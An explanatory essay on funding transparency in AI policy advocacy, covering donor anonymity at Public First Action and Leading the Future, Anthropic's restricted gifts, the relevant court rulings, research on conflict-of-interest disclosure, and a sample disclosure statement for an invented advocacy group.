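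Long grants protect a watchdog better if they also cover the months after a donor decides not to renew. A donor could promise $800,000 a year for three years, plus a final $400,000 if it doesn't renew. The group would then have time to find other money, but the donor might end up paying a group that had stopped doing good work. An independent panel could decide whether the group had broken the agreement, so that a donor couldn't cancel early just because it took offence. The group might still try to please the donor in the third year to get another grant.

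### Public First Action's unnamed donors

Public First Action has a well-known donor, but the public still doesn't know who pays for its election work. Anthropic announced its first gift of $20 million on 12 February 2026. News outlets widely assumed that the money would support candidates. Bloomberg Government's headline, for example, was *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

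In April, Transformer asked Anthropic whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic replied that it had prohibited the use of the money in federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction before, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Transformer thinks the misunderstanding probably helped Public First Action, because Anthropic's apparent backing made it look like a credible opponent for Leading the Future.

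Anthropic was more open about its second $20 million gift. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could fund efforts to elect or defeat candidates in federal, state or local races. It had described a narrower restriction to Transformer.

Because of the restriction, other donors were paying for the election work. By April, Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, and Transformer pointed out that none of the money could have come from Anthropic. The names of the donors behind that money are not public. Six other people had given directly to the super PACs, so their names are on record. Of the six, Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the most, at $500,000. Dario Amodei's $1 million also went directly to a super PAC, which may spend it on campaigns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic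 CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

The anonymous money then grew quickly. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that Public First Action gave $15.4 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, $7.9 million to its Republican one and $1 million to a bipartisan one. These contributions total $24.3 million, more than four times the April figure.

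Anthropic's gifts could have made more election spending legal even though they paid for none of it. Groups usually limit a 501(c)(4)'s election work to just under half of its total spending, so gifts for other purposes raise the limit. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and only $20 million of that came from Anthropic. If the group had spent only the other $60 million, a 49% limit would have allowed about $29 million of election work. Spending Anthropic's $40 million on education and lobbying brings the total to $100 million and the limit to $49 million. The $24.3 million fits under either limit, so the group doesn't seem to have needed the higher one. This calculation is rough because the $80 million may include gifts made directly to the super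 PACs.

Education is also hard to separate from election work. Public First Action ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to ring him about AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the advertisement doesn't necessarily count as political activity under IRS rules, because it didn't tell anyone how to vote. Restricted money could therefore pay for advertisements like this one, even though they would help a politician's reputation.

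### Leading the Future's named donors and hidden suppliers

Leading the Future is more open about its donors than Public First Action. Koltai notes that federal records name the people and the investment firm behind its $125 million. Transformer found Public First Action's secrecy especially awkward because of this contrast, and because Public First Action lists accountability and transparency as its top AI policy issue.

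Leading the Future is somewhat less transparent than this comparison suggests. Its own 501(c)(4), Build American AI, doesn't name its donors either, though Transformer found in April that Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) passing money to super PACs. Perplexity, an AI search company with government contracts, cannot legally spend money on federal elections, but a technically separate entity called Perplex AI gave Leading the Future $100,000.

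The public knows less about who received the network's money. Its two party-specific super PACs paid nearly all their money to the two companies at the centre of the May 2026 complaint, according to Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*. Think Big reported that 96.8% of its spending, more than $6.4 million, went to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, and American Mission reported that 94.4%, more than $4.1 million, went to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

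The law requires a super PAC that pays firms through a shell company to name the firms that do the work, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending*. The Center suggests, without direct evidence, that advertising firms may have wanted to avoid the publicity of working against AI regulation, or the anger of politicians who expect their suppliers to serve only one party.

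Someone who wants to know whose interests an advertisement serves needs the donors' names more than the suppliers'. Leading the Future is more open about its donors than Public First Action. But if the complaint is correct, Leading the Future's super PACs may have broken the law, while Public First Action's use of a 501(c)(4) to keep donors anonymous is legal and common.

Ordinary voters would struggle to trace either network's money. Koltai found that one super PAC, Think Big, ran an advertisement praising a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another, American Mission, ran one calling a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". The same organisation funded both super PACs, and neither advertisement mentioned AI. Viewers would have had to look up each super PAC in federal records to find the connection.

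The Campaign Legal Center wants stronger disclosure rules and, in the longer term, an end to unlimited election spending. In *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), it says that AI companies, their leaders and their investors have given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups to try to elect friendly candidates. It names Anthropic among these donors but doesn't separate out gifts that can't be used for elections, so the total is a poor guide to what the industry spent on candidates.

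### Whether donors should be able to stay anonymous

The legal case for anonymity comes from the civil rights movement. In the 1950s, Alabama demanded the membership lists of the NAACP, which campaigned for the rights of Black Americans. The group refused, and a state court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the group, because members whose names had become public had lost their jobs and faced threats of violence.

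The court extended this protection in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). California had required charities to give the state the names of their major donors. The state was supposed to keep the names confidential but had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the documents listing them online. The court struck down the requirement by six votes to three for all charities, including those whose donors had no particular reason to fear reprisals. The state could not justify collecting so many names when its investigators rarely used them.

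The court has treated elections differently. In *Citizens United*, which allowed companies to spend without limit on elections, eight of the nine justices also upheld rules requiring those who pay for election advertisements to identify themselves. The court thought voters could use this information to judge the message. All three decisions concern what the government may demand, so they don't settle what a group ought to publish voluntarily.

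Some donors in this field have good reason to want anonymity. An OpenAI engineer who funds the company's critics may fear for their job, and someone who hopes to work in government may not want a public record of their politics. OpenAI subpoenaed its critics for information about their funders, which could have exposed people who had given in confidence. If small watchdogs had to name every donor, they would probably lose some of the supporters who know most about the companies.

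These arguments are much weaker for the donors behind Public First Action's $24.3 million. People who can give millions of dollars to influence elections are usually less vulnerable than NAACP members in 1950s Alabama, and voters have more reason to want to know their names. Some of them might own shares in a company that would gain from rules that hurt OpenAI, and the public can't rule that out. Cohen told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) this way "seems pretty standard", which is true, but it only shows that other groups do it too.

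The argument that these donors risk retaliation could also be made for the firms that make Leading the Future's advertisements. If the Campaign Legal Center has guessed their motive correctly, those firms are also hiding because they fear the consequences of an unpopular position.

Naming donors can also help a group's own staff. Jessica Huseman, editorial director of the non-profit newsroom Votebeat, told the Columbia Journalism Review that if her organisation published something out of character, its reporters should be able to look at the donor list and see who had just given a large sum. Researchers at a watchdog could check on their managers in the same way.

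A group can keep its donors' names private and still disclose their interests. Public First Action could publish how much of its election money came from employees of each AI company, from investors in those companies and from everyone else, and have an outside accountant confirm the figures. Readers would then know if, for example, 60% of the money came from people with Anthropic shares. They would still have to trust the accountant, and a category with only one donor might identify that donor.

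Big donors to election work should normally agree to be named, and those who won't can fund a group's research or education instead. Small donors to watchdogs have a better claim to privacy, provided the group publishes the share of its income that comes from people with a stake in AI companies.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even full disclosure may not protect the person taking the advice. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of the coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, gave each volunteer a suggested value. The researchers paid some advisers more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate and others more when it was high. Only some of the volunteers whose advisers profited from high estimates knew about this.

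Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with an incentive to push estimates up suggested about $20 when volunteers didn't know about the incentive and about $24 when they did. Volunteers who knew of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Their estimates were worse than those of volunteers who didn't know, and their advisers earned more.

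Cain and his colleagues suggested that advisers may exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount what they say, and may also feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned the listener. In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people sometimes felt pressure to follow advice after a disclosure, because rejecting it would have implied that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when people could decide in private.

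These were small, one-off experiments with strangers, whereas somebody who publishes recommendations under their own name has a reputation to protect. A donor reading a post at home also feels less pressure than one answering a friend in person. But the researchers could count the coins, while a donor may never learn what a lobbying gift achieved, so an adviser who exaggerates its value is unlikely to be found out.

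Disclosure works better when advisers can avoid the conflict. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who could turn down a conflict of interest were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Someone who plans to recommend AI policy groups could therefore sell their AI shares first, or leave out groups that employ their friends.

### A model disclosure statement

A disclosure is more useful if it helps readers correct for the adviser's bias. Readers can't tell from "I have ties to the industry" how large the ties are or which way they might bias the advice. An estimate from someone without those ties gives readers a figure to compare with the adviser's own. The following statement is for a post recommending Example Action, an invented 501(c)(4) that lobbies for compulsory audits of AI companies.

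> I worked at Anthropic until 2025, and its shares make up about 60% of my wealth. Compulsory audits would cost Anthropic money but might hurt its competitors more, so I don't know which way this biases me. Example Action's policy director is a close friend, which probably makes me too favourable to the group. Nobody pays me for this recommendation, and I get nothing if you donate. I gave the group $20,000 in March 2026, so changing my mind would be embarrassing. I compared it with four other groups. I turned down two because I couldn't find evidence that they had influenced a bill, and two because they already had more than a year of reserves. I think a dollar to Example Action does about twice as much good as a dollar to the best of those four. That estimate would be 1.5 times without a private conversation with a Senate aide, which I have left out of this statement. A former congressional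 aide with no AI shares and no friends at any of the groups read the same evidence and estimated 1.2 times. Her comments are below, including her view that I give the group too much credit for one amendment. Example Action says 15% of its income last year came from employees of AI companies, but I haven't seen its accounts. I will withdraw this recommendation if the group hasn't hired a second lobbyist by June 2027. I will update this statement if I sell my shares, take a job with the group or learn that any of this is wrong.
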